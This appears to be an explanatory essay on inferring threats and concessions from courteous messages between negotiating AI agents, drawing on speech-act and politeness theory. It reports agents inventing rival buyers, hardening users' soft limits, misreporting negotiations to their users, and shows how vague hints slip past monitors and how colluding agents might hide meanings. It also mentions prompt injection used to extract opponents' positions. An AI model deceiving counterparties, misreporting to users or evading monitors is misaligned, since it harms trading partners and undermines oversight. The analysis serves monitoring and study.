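# Reading Strategic Intent in Polite Negotiations Between AI Agents

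## What would it mean to read the intent behind a polite message?

Companies and individuals have begun to let AI agents bargain for them. An agent is a language model that acts for someone; Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of digital markets, treat agents as market participants "that can search, negotiate, and transact directly". When two agents bargain, they mostly exchange messages and offers in ordinary prose, and they are usually courteous. They still make threats and concessions, keep their limits undisclosed, and sometimes make promises they do not mean to keep. Reading strategic intent means inferring from a courteous message what the agent is doing in the bargaining. People have long practised this skill on letters from suppliers, landlords and foreign ministries, but it is much less clear how well it carries over when a model writes the letter.

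### One message, three readers

Take an invented case. A manufacturer's agent is buying components from a supplier's agent. The buyer has offered $90 a unit, then $94, then $95. The seller has asked for $110, then $106, then $104. Nine dollars still separate them when the buyer sends a message with no number in it:

> "We value this partnership and are confident we can find a figure that suits us both. If that proves difficult this week, we would naturally want to see how others have approached their sourcing."

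A casual reader will probably take this message for goodwill. The buyer seems to like the supplier and expect an agreement, and saying it may look into how other firms buy their parts if the talks drag on sounds like sensible planning.

A professional negotiator reads the message alongside the offers. The buyer raised its offer by $4 and then by $1, and negotiators tend to take shrinking steps as a sign that the other side is near its limit. "This week" sounds like a deadline. "How others have approached their sourcing" literally refers to other buyers, but it is also an indirect threat to ask the seller's competitors for a quote if the price doesn't come down. The opening sentence, however, suggests that the buyer can go higher. It expresses confidence about finding a figure that suits both sides, and a buyer truly stuck at $95 would have little reason for that confidence when the asking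 price is $104. The negotiator may therefore suspect that the buyer will still offer $97 or $98.

An overseer at the manufacturer would want to know whether anyone authorised the agent to hint at leaving, and whether any other supplier makes this component. If none does, the agent has misled a trading partner in the company's name, even if it did so politely. An overseer at the supplier would want to know whether the supplier's own agent is about to give away several dollars a unit in response to a bluff.

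All of them work from a transcript, which records the messages and offers the agents exchanged but not their private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. A monitor is a person or program that reads transcripts to judge what the agents are doing. It first looks for the move, which is what a message does in the bargaining, such as offering, conceding, refusing, promising or threatening. A concession is a change in a negotiator's offer that favours the other side. The step from $94 to $95 is therefore a concession. The polite message is not a concession because it changes no figure, though it may hint at the next offer.

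Threats and warnings are easy to confuse. In a threat, the speaker says they will make the hearer worse off unless the hearer complies. In a warning, the speaker says a bad outcome is coming but does not offer to bring it about or withhold it. The message would have been a warning if the buyer had written that its finance department cancels unspent budgets every Friday, whatever the agent does.

When a language model writes the message, its "intent" in bargaining means the goal and limit it is working under and what it does next. Somebody could in principle check all of these, and the word need not imply anything about an inner life.

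### Four tasks that come apart

To "read the intent" of the buyer's message can mean any of four things, each harder than the one before.

Naming the move is the easiest of these. The second sentence is most likely a threat to take the order elsewhere, because losing the order would hurt the seller, the buyer would be the one to impose that loss, and a lower price would prevent it. But the wording also fits an agent that plans only to look at industry benchmarks, which gives the buyer deniability, the ability to disown later what the seller understood. Politeness theory, the part of linguistics that studies how speakers spare one another embarrassment and imposition, offers an account of how a courteous sentence can convey a threat and remain deniable. Some experiments avoid the difficulty by adding a field for the agent's intent, which commercial correspondence lacks. The prompts in *Strategic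 Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) make a buyer agent write a private Thought, a public Talk and an Action from a fixed list, and they describe the Action as defining "the real intention of your Talk".

The next step is to infer what the sender wants, and above all its reservation value, the worst deal it would accept before walking away. This is the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take, so a deal is possible only if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If neither agent ever makes an offer it would itself refuse, the transcript proves only that the buyer's limit is $95 or more and the seller's is $104 or less. The same offers could have come from a buyer who would go to $101 and a seller who would take $97, who ought to reach a deal, or from a buyer who stops at $96 and a seller who stops at $103, who cannot.

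A negotiator will go further and extend the pattern. The buyer's second step was a quarter the size of its first, and if the steps keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $95.33. The seller's second step was half its first, which points to a floor of $102. These limits would leave no room for a deal, but the estimates assume that each side's limit determines its steps, and a negotiator can choose steps for effect. INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds* recommends shrinking concessions because they suggest a nearby bottom line "whether this is real or not". In one of the studies it describes, MBA students haggled over a flat with a simulated landlord, whose price came down from $1,500 to $1,200 in either equal or shrinking steps. Although the last price was the same, students who had seen equal steps then offered $811 on average,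 while those who had seen shrinking steps offered $879. (The averages exclude students whose earlier bids had already closed the deal.) The pattern alone had changed what they thought they could get. Few people concede this way naturally. When 150 experienced professionals were asked to plan a series of offers, only 6% chose shrinking steps.

Words about limits can mislead in the same way. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between agents, across seven games and eight models, with and without a simulated user whom one of the agents could consult. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit. The agent then told its counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable". A reader could correctly class that message as a commitment, a claim that one's position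 cannot move, and still be wrong about the user's limit. Agents presented their users' soft preferences as firm limits in about 17% of runs with an active user, compared with 3% without one.

The reader must also judge whether the sender will do what it says. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who held that arguments are judged by their validity, and threats and promises by their credibility. That is a good reason to separate this task from naming the move. A threat can be recognised from its wording, but its credibility depends on whether the buyer has another supplier, what switching would cost, and whether the manufacturer would let its agent walk away, none of which need appear in the transcript. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody. Pan and colleagues record an agent that threatened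 to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. The researchers could mark the claim as false because they knew the game, but the counterpart had only the agent's word. A seller can also make the opposite mistake if, after seeing a hundred empty references to "alternatives", it dismisses a real one and loses the order.

Having enough evidence to act is harder still, partly because some actions require more evidence than others. Suppose the seller's reservation value is $92. It could settle now at $97, or hold out for the $101 it believes the buyer would eventually pay if the buyer is bluffing. Settling earns $5 a unit above the reservation value. Holding out earns $9 if the buyer is bluffing and nothing if the buyer leaves, so settling is better once the chance of the buyer leaving exceeds about 44%. A hunch is enough evidence for that decision, but hardly enough for an overseer considering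 whether to shut the agent down or accuse the manufacturer of bad faith.

Monitoring at scale is even harder when the behaviour is rare. Pan and colleagues found unsupported urgency towards the counterpart, a category that includes invented rival buyers, in 0.9% of runs with an active user. A monitor that read a thousand such transcripts, caught all nine real cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise about twenty false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be under a third, even though it missed no real cases and rarely misjudged a transcript. An operator could reasonably use those alarms to choose transcripts for a person to review, but not to fine anyone.

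The order reflects only difficulty, so a later item doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. For example, a seller who has read in the trade press that the manufacturer signed with a rival last month can predict the departure without interpreting the message.

### Who already negotiates through agents

Procurement is the most established commercial use of negotiating agents. Pactum, which sells these agents to purchasing departments, says Walmart runs autonomous negotiation at scale. It also says its agents work within thresholds that the buyer's team has approved and pass anything outside them to a human. The supplier is often still a person, and Pactum cites a Walmart finding that 85% of suppliers would rather bargain with a bot than with a human. On the consumer side, Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, describes CarEdge, which automates negotiation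 for car buyers, and asks whether dealers should be free to turn such agents away.

The best-documented cases with agents on both sides are experiments, some of them with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in free-form messages, with no fixed protocol and no human sign-off. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in earnest. In one deal, the seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike. The buyer's agent, told by its owner to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, called that a fair price for a bike in good shape, pointed to the repairs this one needed and offered $55. They settled warmly on $65. In another run of the same market, a weaker model sold the bike to the same buyer for $38. Someone who read only the $38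 transcript could not have known that the buyer's side would go to $65. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books for staff in six offices.

The largest trial is a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025, with entrants from more than 40 countries and over 180,000 negotiations between agents. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, which deadlocked more often. If courtesy improves results, designers will ask for it, and a monitor should expect polite messages from both hard and soft bargainers.

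*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, holds that bargaining is becoming an exchange between models "at machine speed and scale". The rules for these negotiations have not kept up. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair result, and is working on norms for negotiation between models. Open questions include how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent.

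### Why overseers fall back on the transcript

Besides the transcript, an overseer can check the deal's price and the owners' views of its fairness, but each has a weakness. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse deals. Across the four runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. The owners of the weaker agents did not notice, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides, against 4.05 for the stronger model's deals. Pan and colleagues also found essentially no correlation between an agent's misbehaviour and its payout, so an overseer who checks only prices will miss lies such as invented buyers and false deadlines.

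Another option is to ask the agent. In Pan and colleagues' study, users could talk to their own agent but could not see what it wrote to the other side. Agents gave their users false or incomplete reports of the negotiation in about 13% of runs, ranging from 1.3% for one model to 46% for another. In one case, an agent urged its user to take the current offer because the seller had supposedly ruled out going any lower, although the seller had said nothing of the kind. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because the users were simulated and another model did the classifying, but this kind of error is found only when someone compares the report with the messages. Reading an agent's private reasoning might help a company that has access to it, but the supplier will not normally be able to read the reasoning of the manufacturer's agent.

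Any threat in the buyer's two sentences is in plain English, which the monitor can read as well as the seller can. The sentences use no secret code or prompt injection, which are different problems. Two colluding agents might agree on secret meanings for "partnership" and "relationship", and a monitor without the key would see only pleasantries. Prompt injection attacks the model that reads the message. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* describes an entrant in the MIT competition that used it to trick opposing agents into revealing their private positions.

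## How can a polite sentence carry a threat or a concession?

The buyer's message contains no explicit threat. To find one, the seller has to infer something the buyer left out, and a monitor has to judge whether that inference was justified. People make such inferences all the time. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and linguists have developed a fairly detailed account of how people do this and why polite speakers leave things unsaid.

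### From words to moves

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people often act by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to deliver on Monday" makes a promise by saying so. Philosophers call this a speech act. Austin called the kind of act a speaker performs with a sentence its force, which is close to what a negotiator means by a move. A sentence's meaning does not determine its force. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A hearer who understands every word may still have to work out which it is, mostly from who is speaking and what that person has the power to do.

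John Searle, who studied under Austin, set out the conditions that different speech acts must meet. A promise, for example, must concern something in the future that the speaker can control. It also expresses an intention, but a speaker who lacks that intention has still promised, though insincerely.

Searle used these conditions to explain indirect speech acts, in which a speaker words a sentence as one kind of act but means it as another. Suppose someone at dinner asks, "Can you pass the salt?" Literally, this is a question about the hearer's ability. But the speaker can already see that the hearer is able to pass the salt, so the hearer assumes the question has some other purpose. A request makes sense only if the hearer can carry it out, so asking about the ability brings the request to mind, and people at dinner are likely to want salt. The hearer therefore understands the question as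 a request. A buyer who asks "Is there any room in that price?" relies on the same reasoning to request a lower price.

Some philosophers doubt that a polite sentence performs a second, indirect speech act. Asking a friend whether he intends to quit smoking may reveal a hope that he will without suggesting that he should. Rod Bertolet argues that every supposed indirect speech act is like this, only a clue to what the speaker wants. The dispute hardly matters to the seller, which learns either way that the buyer may leave. It matters more to a monitor that counts threats, because a buyer that merely lets slip that it is thinking of leaving hasn't threatened anyone. On the view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the buyer has performed the indirect act only if it meant the seller to recognise the act and made that intention discernible.

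Searle's explanation depends on the hearer assuming that the speaker has a point. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, turned that assumption into a theory. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. More specific maxims fall under it: speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs (quantity), not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for an extra thought that would make the speaker cooperative. Grice called a thought conveyed in this way an implicature.

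Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The tutor praises only the student's English and his attendance at tutorials. The employer knows that the tutor taught the student and so could say more, and that the tutor knows more is wanted. If the tutor didn't want to help, he could have declined to write. The employer can make sense of the letter only by supposing that the tutor thinks the student is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down.

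A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as the tutor could have done by adding that the student is also a fine philosopher. An implicature can also be indeterminate. If several thoughts would each make sense of the remark, then on Grice's account the speaker has conveyed something like "one of these", and the list may be open-ended. Hearers also work out implicatures partly from background knowledge that they and the speaker know they share, which a monitor often lacks. If this buyer used the same phrase last spring and then took its order elsewhere, the seller will remember, but a monitor couldn't learn this from this week's transcript.

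Speakers can also depart from the maxims without implying anything. A seller can openly opt out by saying "I can't discuss our costs." Or the seller can quietly break the maxim of quantity by listing every cost that rose and omitting the ones that fell, which is likely to mislead the buyer.

### What politeness leaves out

Grice only mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim that people observe, and Brown and Levinson developed the idea in *Politeness* (1987). They found close parallels in how speakers of different languages word polite remarks, and explained them by two wishes that make up a person's face. Positive face is the wish to have others approve of oneself and one's wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes in the speaker or the hearer. A bargaining threat goes against the hearer's negative face because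 it narrows the hearer's choices. A concession can make the speaker lose face, since a seller who comes down to $102 admits that $104 was not its limit.

Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers weigh such an act roughly as follows:

W = D + P + R

The weight of an act (W) depends on the social distance between the two people (D), the hearer's power over the speaker (P), and how serious an imposition their culture considers the act to be (R). The heavier the act, the more cautiously people word it. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu saw the effect of power when they asked airline captains and first officers how they would tell each other to steer around a thunderstorm. Captains overwhelmingly chose commands, while first officers hinted.

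A reader cannot infer from elaborate courtesy alone that the sender is doing something serious, because many combinations of D, P and R give the same total. On an invented scale from 1 to 5, a trivial request to a powerful stranger (D = 4, P = 4, R = 1) totals 9, and so does a grave threat to a familiar partner with little power (D = 2, P = 2, R = 5). A reader who knows the relationship could subtract D and P to estimate R, but only if the sender adjusts its courtesy to the occasion, which an agent instructed to be warm in every message may not do.

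Brown and Levinson arranged the speaker's options in five strategies. The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face*, a teaching page, illustrates them with someone who discovers at a bus stop that they have no money. "Give me some money!" is bald. "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow" is positive politeness, which appeals to friendship. Apologising for the trouble and asking whether one could possibly borrow some money is negative politeness, which acknowledges the imposition. Remarking that one forgot to go to the bank is off-record, because the hearer has to infer the request. The last option is to walk home. In the running example, a threat from the buyer and a concession from the seller might look like this:

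| Strategy | The buyer threatens | The seller concedes | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | "Agree to $97 by Friday or we'll give this order to another supplier." | "We'll take $102." | Only whether the speaker means it |
| Positive politeness | "We've built something good here, so let's settle on $97 by Friday and not see this order go elsewhere." | "We both want this to work, so let's call it $102." | Who would take the order away, and which side has given ground |
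| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to press you, but if you could come nearer to $97 this week, it might not be necessary to approach anyone else." | "I hesitate to suggest it, but might something around $102 be of interest?" | The exact figure, and how firmly the speaker stands behind the penalty or the offer |
| Off-record | "Several other suppliers have been in touch this week." | "There is sometimes a little flexibility on orders of this size." | The figure, the condition, and whether there is a threat or an offer at all |

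A polite sentence can lose information through particular devices, such as "let's", "might", a missing subject or a missing condition, rather than through courtesy itself. A buyer could write "We have loved working with you, and I'm truly sorry, but on Friday we will give this order to another supplier unless the price is $97", which is polite and complete. A monitor would therefore do better to look for these devices than to score the overall tone. In the bottom row, the seller's remark is strictly only a hint at a concession, because no offer has changed. The University of Southampton handout *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) explains that someone who speaks off-record "cannot be held to a particular intent".

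A threat can only influence the other side if they know about it. If the buyer asks a rival for a quote but never tells the seller, the seller has no reason to give in. A concession doesn't have to be put into words, though. The seller can enter $102 as its next offer, and a monitor will find that easier to interpret than most of the sentences above.

### The buyer's message, clause by clause

"We value this partnership" is positive politeness. It would fit almost any business letter, so it is poor evidence about the price. However, it mentions the relationship that the second sentence puts at risk.

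The buyer's phrase "are confident we can find a figure that suits us both" adds optimism and a "we" that includes the seller, two more devices of positive politeness. The seller has just asked for $104. A buyer willing to pay that would normally accept, since no other reply would be as useful, so the seller can infer by the maxim of quantity that the buyer refuses $104. The buyer also suggests that some other figure would do, without specifying who should move. Since the buyer has offered nothing new, the seller will probably take this as a request to come down.

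The next clause is "If that proves difficult this week". By writing "difficult" instead of "fails", the buyer softens the message and avoids blaming anyone. The buyer would have little reason to write "this week" unless the timing mattered, so the seller infers a deadline. Strictly, the buyer has said only what it would do if the talks went badly. But hearers tend to take such an "if" as "only if", so the seller concludes that agreeing soon would stop the buyer from looking around. The threat depends on that conclusion, because a threat has to leave the hearer a way to avoid the penalty.

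In "we would naturally want to see", the buyer is the one who acts, so what follows is under its control. But the buyer commits only to wanting to see something. "Naturally" makes this sound like what any sensible firm would do, so it is harder to resent.

The last clause, "how others have approached their sourcing", requires the most interpretation. Other firms' purchasing is relevant to a message about this seller's price only if it bears on that price, as it would if those firms buy the part for less elsewhere and this buyer could do the same. The buyer can expect the seller to work this out and does nothing to prevent it. By Grice's reasoning, the buyer has implicated that it may take its order to a competitor. But the clause would also be relevant if the buyer only wanted benchmark prices, or the terms that the seller's other customers already get. All of these put pressure on the price,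 though the seller would lose the order only if the buyer switched. The seller can therefore be fairly sure that the buyer is applying pressure and less sure that it is making a threat.

A blunt version would be "We won't pay $104. Come down by the end of the week, or we may buy from someone else." If challenged, the buyer could add "though we have no plans to change supplier" without contradicting anything it wrote. It would have more trouble explaining away the refusal of $104.

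### Threats, warnings, favours and regrets

A threat, like a promise, is about a future event the speaker controls, while a warning can be about one the speaker doesn't control. A buyer who writes "If we can't agree by Friday, I'll move the order" is making a threat, but "If we can't agree by Friday, a new import tariff will raise your costs" is a warning. "If we can't agree by Friday, the order will be at risk" could be either, because the buyer doesn't say who or what puts it at risk.

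Courteous writers routinely state a general rule and leave out the person who applies it, as in "Visitors sign the ledger". This is a technique of negative politeness, and a buying agent uses it when it writes "Orders without an agreed price lapse on Friday". If the rule exists and the agent can't change it, the sentence is a warning. If the agent made the rule up, the sentence is a threat presented as a warning, and also a lie. The wording is the same in both cases, so a monitor has to check the manufacturer's actual policy.

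Sentences are also harder to classify when an agent writes for a company. The agent may have no power over a finance department that cancels unspent budgets every Friday, but the manufacturer does. The sentence is a warning if we judge it as the agent's own act. But if the manufacturer introduced the deadline to pressure its suppliers, it is making a threat through an agent that can truthfully say it doesn't control the deadline. An overseer has to decide whether it is classifying the agent's act or the manufacturer's before it can choose a label.

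Polite wording also disguises concessions and refusals. Suppose the seller writes, "As a special gesture to a valued partner, we can exceptionally offer $102." This presents the concession as a gift, so the buyer may feel that it owes something in return. But the $2 concession is no larger than the seller's previous one. "As a courtesy, we'll hold $104 for you until Friday" sounds just as generous, but it leaves the price unchanged and adds a deadline.

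Polite refusals are often phrased as regret. "Unfortunately, we're not in a position to go below $104 at this time" spares the buyer's feelings by suggesting that the seller would like to help but can't. The refusal is clear, but the reason is a factual claim and may be false. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents often turned their users' preferences into firm limits. A seller at its true floor would also have less reason to add "at this time," so the buyer may infer that the price could still fall, though many people add the phrase to every refusal out of habit.

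### When cultures and interests differ

These readings assume that the writer and the reader share conventions of politeness. Brown and Levinson presented their theory as universal. The linguist Pérez Hernández notes that they supported it with evidence from English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language, and that others have repeatedly disputed the claim. Brown and Levinson counted offers and thanks as threats to face, but in Persian conversation, making an offer or expressing thanks (often a way of declining) can enhance people's standing by showing that they know and respect the social rules. Japanese speakers use honorifics even when they aren't threatening face, so a monitor that treated formality as a sign of hidden pressure would raise false alarms.

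Locher and Watts (2005) object that Brown and Levinson explain only how people soften face-threatening acts, and that calling this a theory of politeness stretches the word beyond what people themselves consider polite. For reading negotiations, though, the softening is the useful part. Brown's later review, *Politeness and impoliteness* (2017), describes a shift in the field towards studying politeness as something people negotiate within a particular interaction and culture. This is a reason not to assume that the five strategies have fixed meanings.

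A more basic objection is that Grice's hearer assumes the speaker is trying to help, but a buyer who wants to pay less is not trying to help the seller. Davies (2000) argues that linguists tend to confuse Grice's technical sense of cooperation with the everyday one. Grice did allow for conflict, writing that two people mending a car together share an immediate aim even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Bargainers likewise share the aim of exchanging intelligible offers while disagreeing about the price.

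Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, think this concedes too little. In their main example, a lawyer asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but he had also had a personal account. Almost everyone takes the reply as a "no", even people who know the facts and don't believe he was trying to be helpful. Asher and Lascarides argue that if hearers drew implicatures only from speakers they trusted, the reply would have conveyed nothing. They conclude that hearers rely on the expectation that a reply connects with the question. They use the term "rhetorical cooperativity" for keeping to the outward form of a cooperative conversation without sharing its goals, as Bronston did. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier paper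 of theirs, defends Grice, arguing that people still cooperate linguistically when their other preferences conflict. Both sides agree that hearers draw the inference, so the seller may read a threat into the buyer's message even though it doesn't trust the buyer.

Conflict of interest does weaken the seller's right to hold the buyer to that reading. Asher and Lascarides call an implicature safe if one can reliably treat it as part of the public record, and they test for safety with a small game. The lawyer assigns probability p to the witness wanting to mislead him. If he takes the reply as a "no", he gains 2 if the witness is straightforward and loses 2 if not. If he treats it as no answer, he gets 0. Taking it as a "no" therefore has an expected value of −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p, which is positive as long as p is below one half. People usually mean to answer, so the lawyer puts p below one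 half and accepts the "no".

The lawyer has forgotten that the witness could have just said "no". Suppose that 30 witnesses in 100 want to mislead and none of them would give that plain answer, while 56 of the 70 straightforward witnesses would. That leaves 44 who answer indirectly, 30 of whom are misleading him. Now p is about 0.68 and the expected value is about −0.7, so he should not take the implied "no" as given. The payoffs are from Asher and Lascarides, but the counts are invented. The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion when it overturned Bronston's perjury conviction on the grounds that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. Asher and Lascarides think that if Bronston had said that *only* his company had an account, he could not have disowned the "no".

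Politeness changes this calculation because it gives straightforward people a reason to be indirect too. Suppose 63 of 70 straightforward buyers would also hint at leaving, even when they could threaten it openly. Then only 30 of the 93 hinting buyers want to mislead, so p falls to about 0.32 and the reading passes the test. This may be why someone who asks indirectly for the salt at dinner can't plausibly deny having asked for it. Similarly, a buyer would find it harder to deny the threat in a stock phrase such as "explore our alternatives" than in an unusual remark about how others have approached their sourcing. To apply the test to an agent, a monitor would need to know how often that agent makes threats openly.

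The seller can more simply ask, "Do you mean that you'll place this order with another supplier if we haven't agreed by Friday?" By answering yes or no, the buyer either puts the threat on record or withdraws it. The answer may be false, and Asher and Lascarides separate what a speaker is committed to from whether anyone should believe it. Asking is also risky for the seller, because a buyer that has said yes may feel obliged to leave when it could otherwise have abandoned the threat.

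## Why stay vague when both sides understand?

An open threat would have been shorter and clearer than the buyer's message, and the seller would have drawn much the same conclusion from it. Courtesy explains some of the vagueness, but people also hint when they have no one's feelings to protect, as when they offer a bribe. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee trace the habit to conflict between speaker and listener. A speaker who doesn't know whether a listener will cooperate or retaliate can word a message so that a friendly listener will act on it and a hostile one will overlook it.

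### The driver and the policeman

Their main example is a driver whom a policeman has stopped for running a red light. A ticket costs $100. A corrupt officer would take $50 to forget about it, but an honest officer would arrest the driver for offering, which would cost him $1,000. The driver can't tell which kind of officer he is facing. (The $50 bribe is from Pinker and colleagues, while the other two amounts are invented.)

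Let q be the share of officers who are corrupt. If the driver says "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50", his expected cost is

50q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 − 950q

This is less than the $100 ticket only if q is above 900/950, or about 0.947, so he should keep quiet and pay the fine unless more than 18 officers in 19 are corrupt.

He could also say "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here." Suppose a corrupt officer takes the hint, and an honest officer also understands it but writes an ordinary ticket, because no court would convict anyone on those words. The expected cost is now

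50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 50q

The hint never costs more than the ticket, and it costs less if there are any corrupt officers at all.

| Share of corrupt officers | Say nothing | Offer the bribe openly | Hint at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 50% | $100 | $525 | $75 |
| 90% | $100 | $145 | $55 |
| 96% | $100 | $88 | $52 |
| 100% | $100 | $50 | $50 |

A hint has this advantage only if honest and corrupt officers respond to it differently. Suppose instead that every officer, honest or corrupt, has an even chance of acting on the hint. If half of them are corrupt, the driver is equally likely to face the $525 gamble or the $100 ticket. The hint then costs $312.50 on average, so he would do better to say nothing. If 96% are corrupt, the hint costs $94 on average, and he would do better to make the offer openly. Pinker and colleagues show that when both kinds of officer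 respond to any given wording in the same way, the best choice is always silence or a plain offer.

A hint therefore helps the driver only if the honest officer needs to be surer than the corrupt one before acting. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, illustrate this with a corrupt officer who takes the money once he is 80% sure that the driver is offering a bribe, and an honest officer who makes an arrest only at 99%. The honest officer is cautious because some innocent drivers make similar remarks, a wrongful arrest could lead to a lawsuit, and a prosecutor would have to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. If nine in ten drivers who use a certain phrase mean it as a bribe, both officers can be 90% sure that a driver who uses it is offering one. The corrupt officer then takes the money, while the honest officer writes a ticket but makes no arrest.

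The driver can work up to the bribe gradually instead of having to guess the right wording at the first attempt. In Pinker and colleagues' description, he remarks on the beautiful morning, apologizes, praises the police, and then asks about avoiding the paperwork. He can watch the officer's reaction at each step and stop if it looks bad. A negotiating agent could do the same over several messages, and a monitor that judged each message separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

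### Do people choose their words this way?

Lee and Pinker asked Harvard students to imagine driving through eight counties of a fictional former Soviet republic and being stopped by a policeman in each. The share of honest officers and the price of a ticket varied by county. The students divided 100 points among four possible replies, ranging from "I've really learned my lesson" to an open offer of a fifty. They preferred vaguer wordings where more officers were honest, and more direct ones where the ticket was expensive compared with the bribe. They also thought an honest officer was less likely to arrest them for a hint than a corrupt officer was to accept it, a difference the theory depends on. The answers followed the payoffs, though the analysis included only 23 students and the bribes were hypothetical.

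In a larger experiment, 114 people recruited online predicted how a character would word several requests. These included asking a colleague for a favour and a professor's threat that a student would lose her scholarship unless she worked in his lab. Lee and Pinker made the favour more or less awkward by varying the hearer's power, how well the two people knew each other, and how much time the favour would take, but only 21% to 34% of participants chose a hint for it. When the favour was awkward, most chose a direct request with plenty of apology. For the threat, 86% chose a hint, although they did not rate the professor's demand as more awkward on those three measures.

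This counts against placing off-record speech at the far end of a scale of politeness, as Brown and Levinson did. It also gives a monitor something to look for. A long apology before a request is probably just consideration, but an oblique remark where a plain request would have been acceptable suggests the writer worried about how some reader would react. But the evidence is about what people expect others to say, and agents may have different habits.

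### A monitor in the honest officer's place

The driver faces one officer and doesn't know the officer's type, but a negotiating agent's message may have two readers whose types it knows: the other agent and a monitor.

Suppose that the buyer and the seller negotiate on an online marketplace that forbids threats and fines a buyer $10,000 for making one. The order is for 1,000 units, and a believable threat to leave would bring the price down by $3 a unit, saving the buyer $3,000. The marketplace's monitor reads a share r of all transcripts. An open threat is then worth 3,000 − 10,000r to the buyer on average, so it pays only if the monitor reads fewer than 30% of transcripts. (All these figures are invented.)

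Suppose the seller gives in once it is 70% sure it faces a threat, while the marketplace imposes a fine only when its monitor is 95% sure. A message that leaves both of them 85% sure gains the buyer $3,000 without a fine, however many transcripts the monitor reads. If the marketplace went from checking a tenth of its transcripts to checking all of them, buyers would switch from open threats to hints. Threats would no longer appear in the marketplace's records, but sellers would still lose $3,000 an order.

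The marketplace could impose fines at 70% instead, but it would then punish more buyers who only wanted to compare prices.

People change their wording when someone is watching. In *What happens in vagueness*, Massenkoff, DeScioli and colleagues (2025) had participants play a game in which a schemer and an accomplice could take money from a third person, the mark, if they coordinated. Schemers could choose a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid", and they did so more often under the eye of a cop. It usually persuaded the accomplice to join in. In a second experiment, the schemers wrote their own messages. These were vaguer when the cop was watching, and the accomplices again generally understood and went along.

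Observers, too, punished vague messages less. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with language models in these roles. The models acting as monitors often recognised a vague message as an attempt to collude but still penalised it less than an open one.

The accomplice stands to gain by taking the hint, but the seller stands to lose $3,000, so it has a reason to pretend not to notice and reply about delivery dates. The buyer must then drop the threat or make it plainer, and a plainer threat brings it closer to the monitor's 95%. Hints are therefore probably safer for two agents cheating a third party than for one agent trying to frighten the other. The experiment by Massenkoff and colleagues is direct evidence only about the first case.

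### When nobody is in any doubt

The driver's hint works because the officer might have misunderstood it. People also hint even when the meaning is obvious and the listener is friendly. Many of the students still preferred to be somewhat vague in the imaginary counties where every officer took bribes, although an open offer carried no risk there.

Pinker and colleagues think part of the reason is the relationship between the two people. They follow the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who holds that most relationships fit one of a few patterns, such as authority, sharing or even exchange, and that people feel awkward when somebody applies the wrong one. They cite a magazine writer assigned to bribe his way to a table at popular restaurants. Nobody would have arrested him for trying, but the prospect made him anxious, and he kept to lines such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation".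 A head waiter expects to decide who sits where, and openly offering him cash would have treated him as someone selling a table. Similarly, a buyer that has spent months calling a supplier its partner would find it awkward to issue an ultimatum, even if no rule forbade it.

The other part of their explanation relies on the difference between two people both knowing something and its being common knowledge between them. Economists and philosophers call a fact common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without limit. Lee and Pinker illustrate this with the story of the emperor's new clothes. The boy who shouts that the emperor is naked tells the crowd only what they can already see, but afterwards each of them knows that all the others have seen it too, and they can laugh together.

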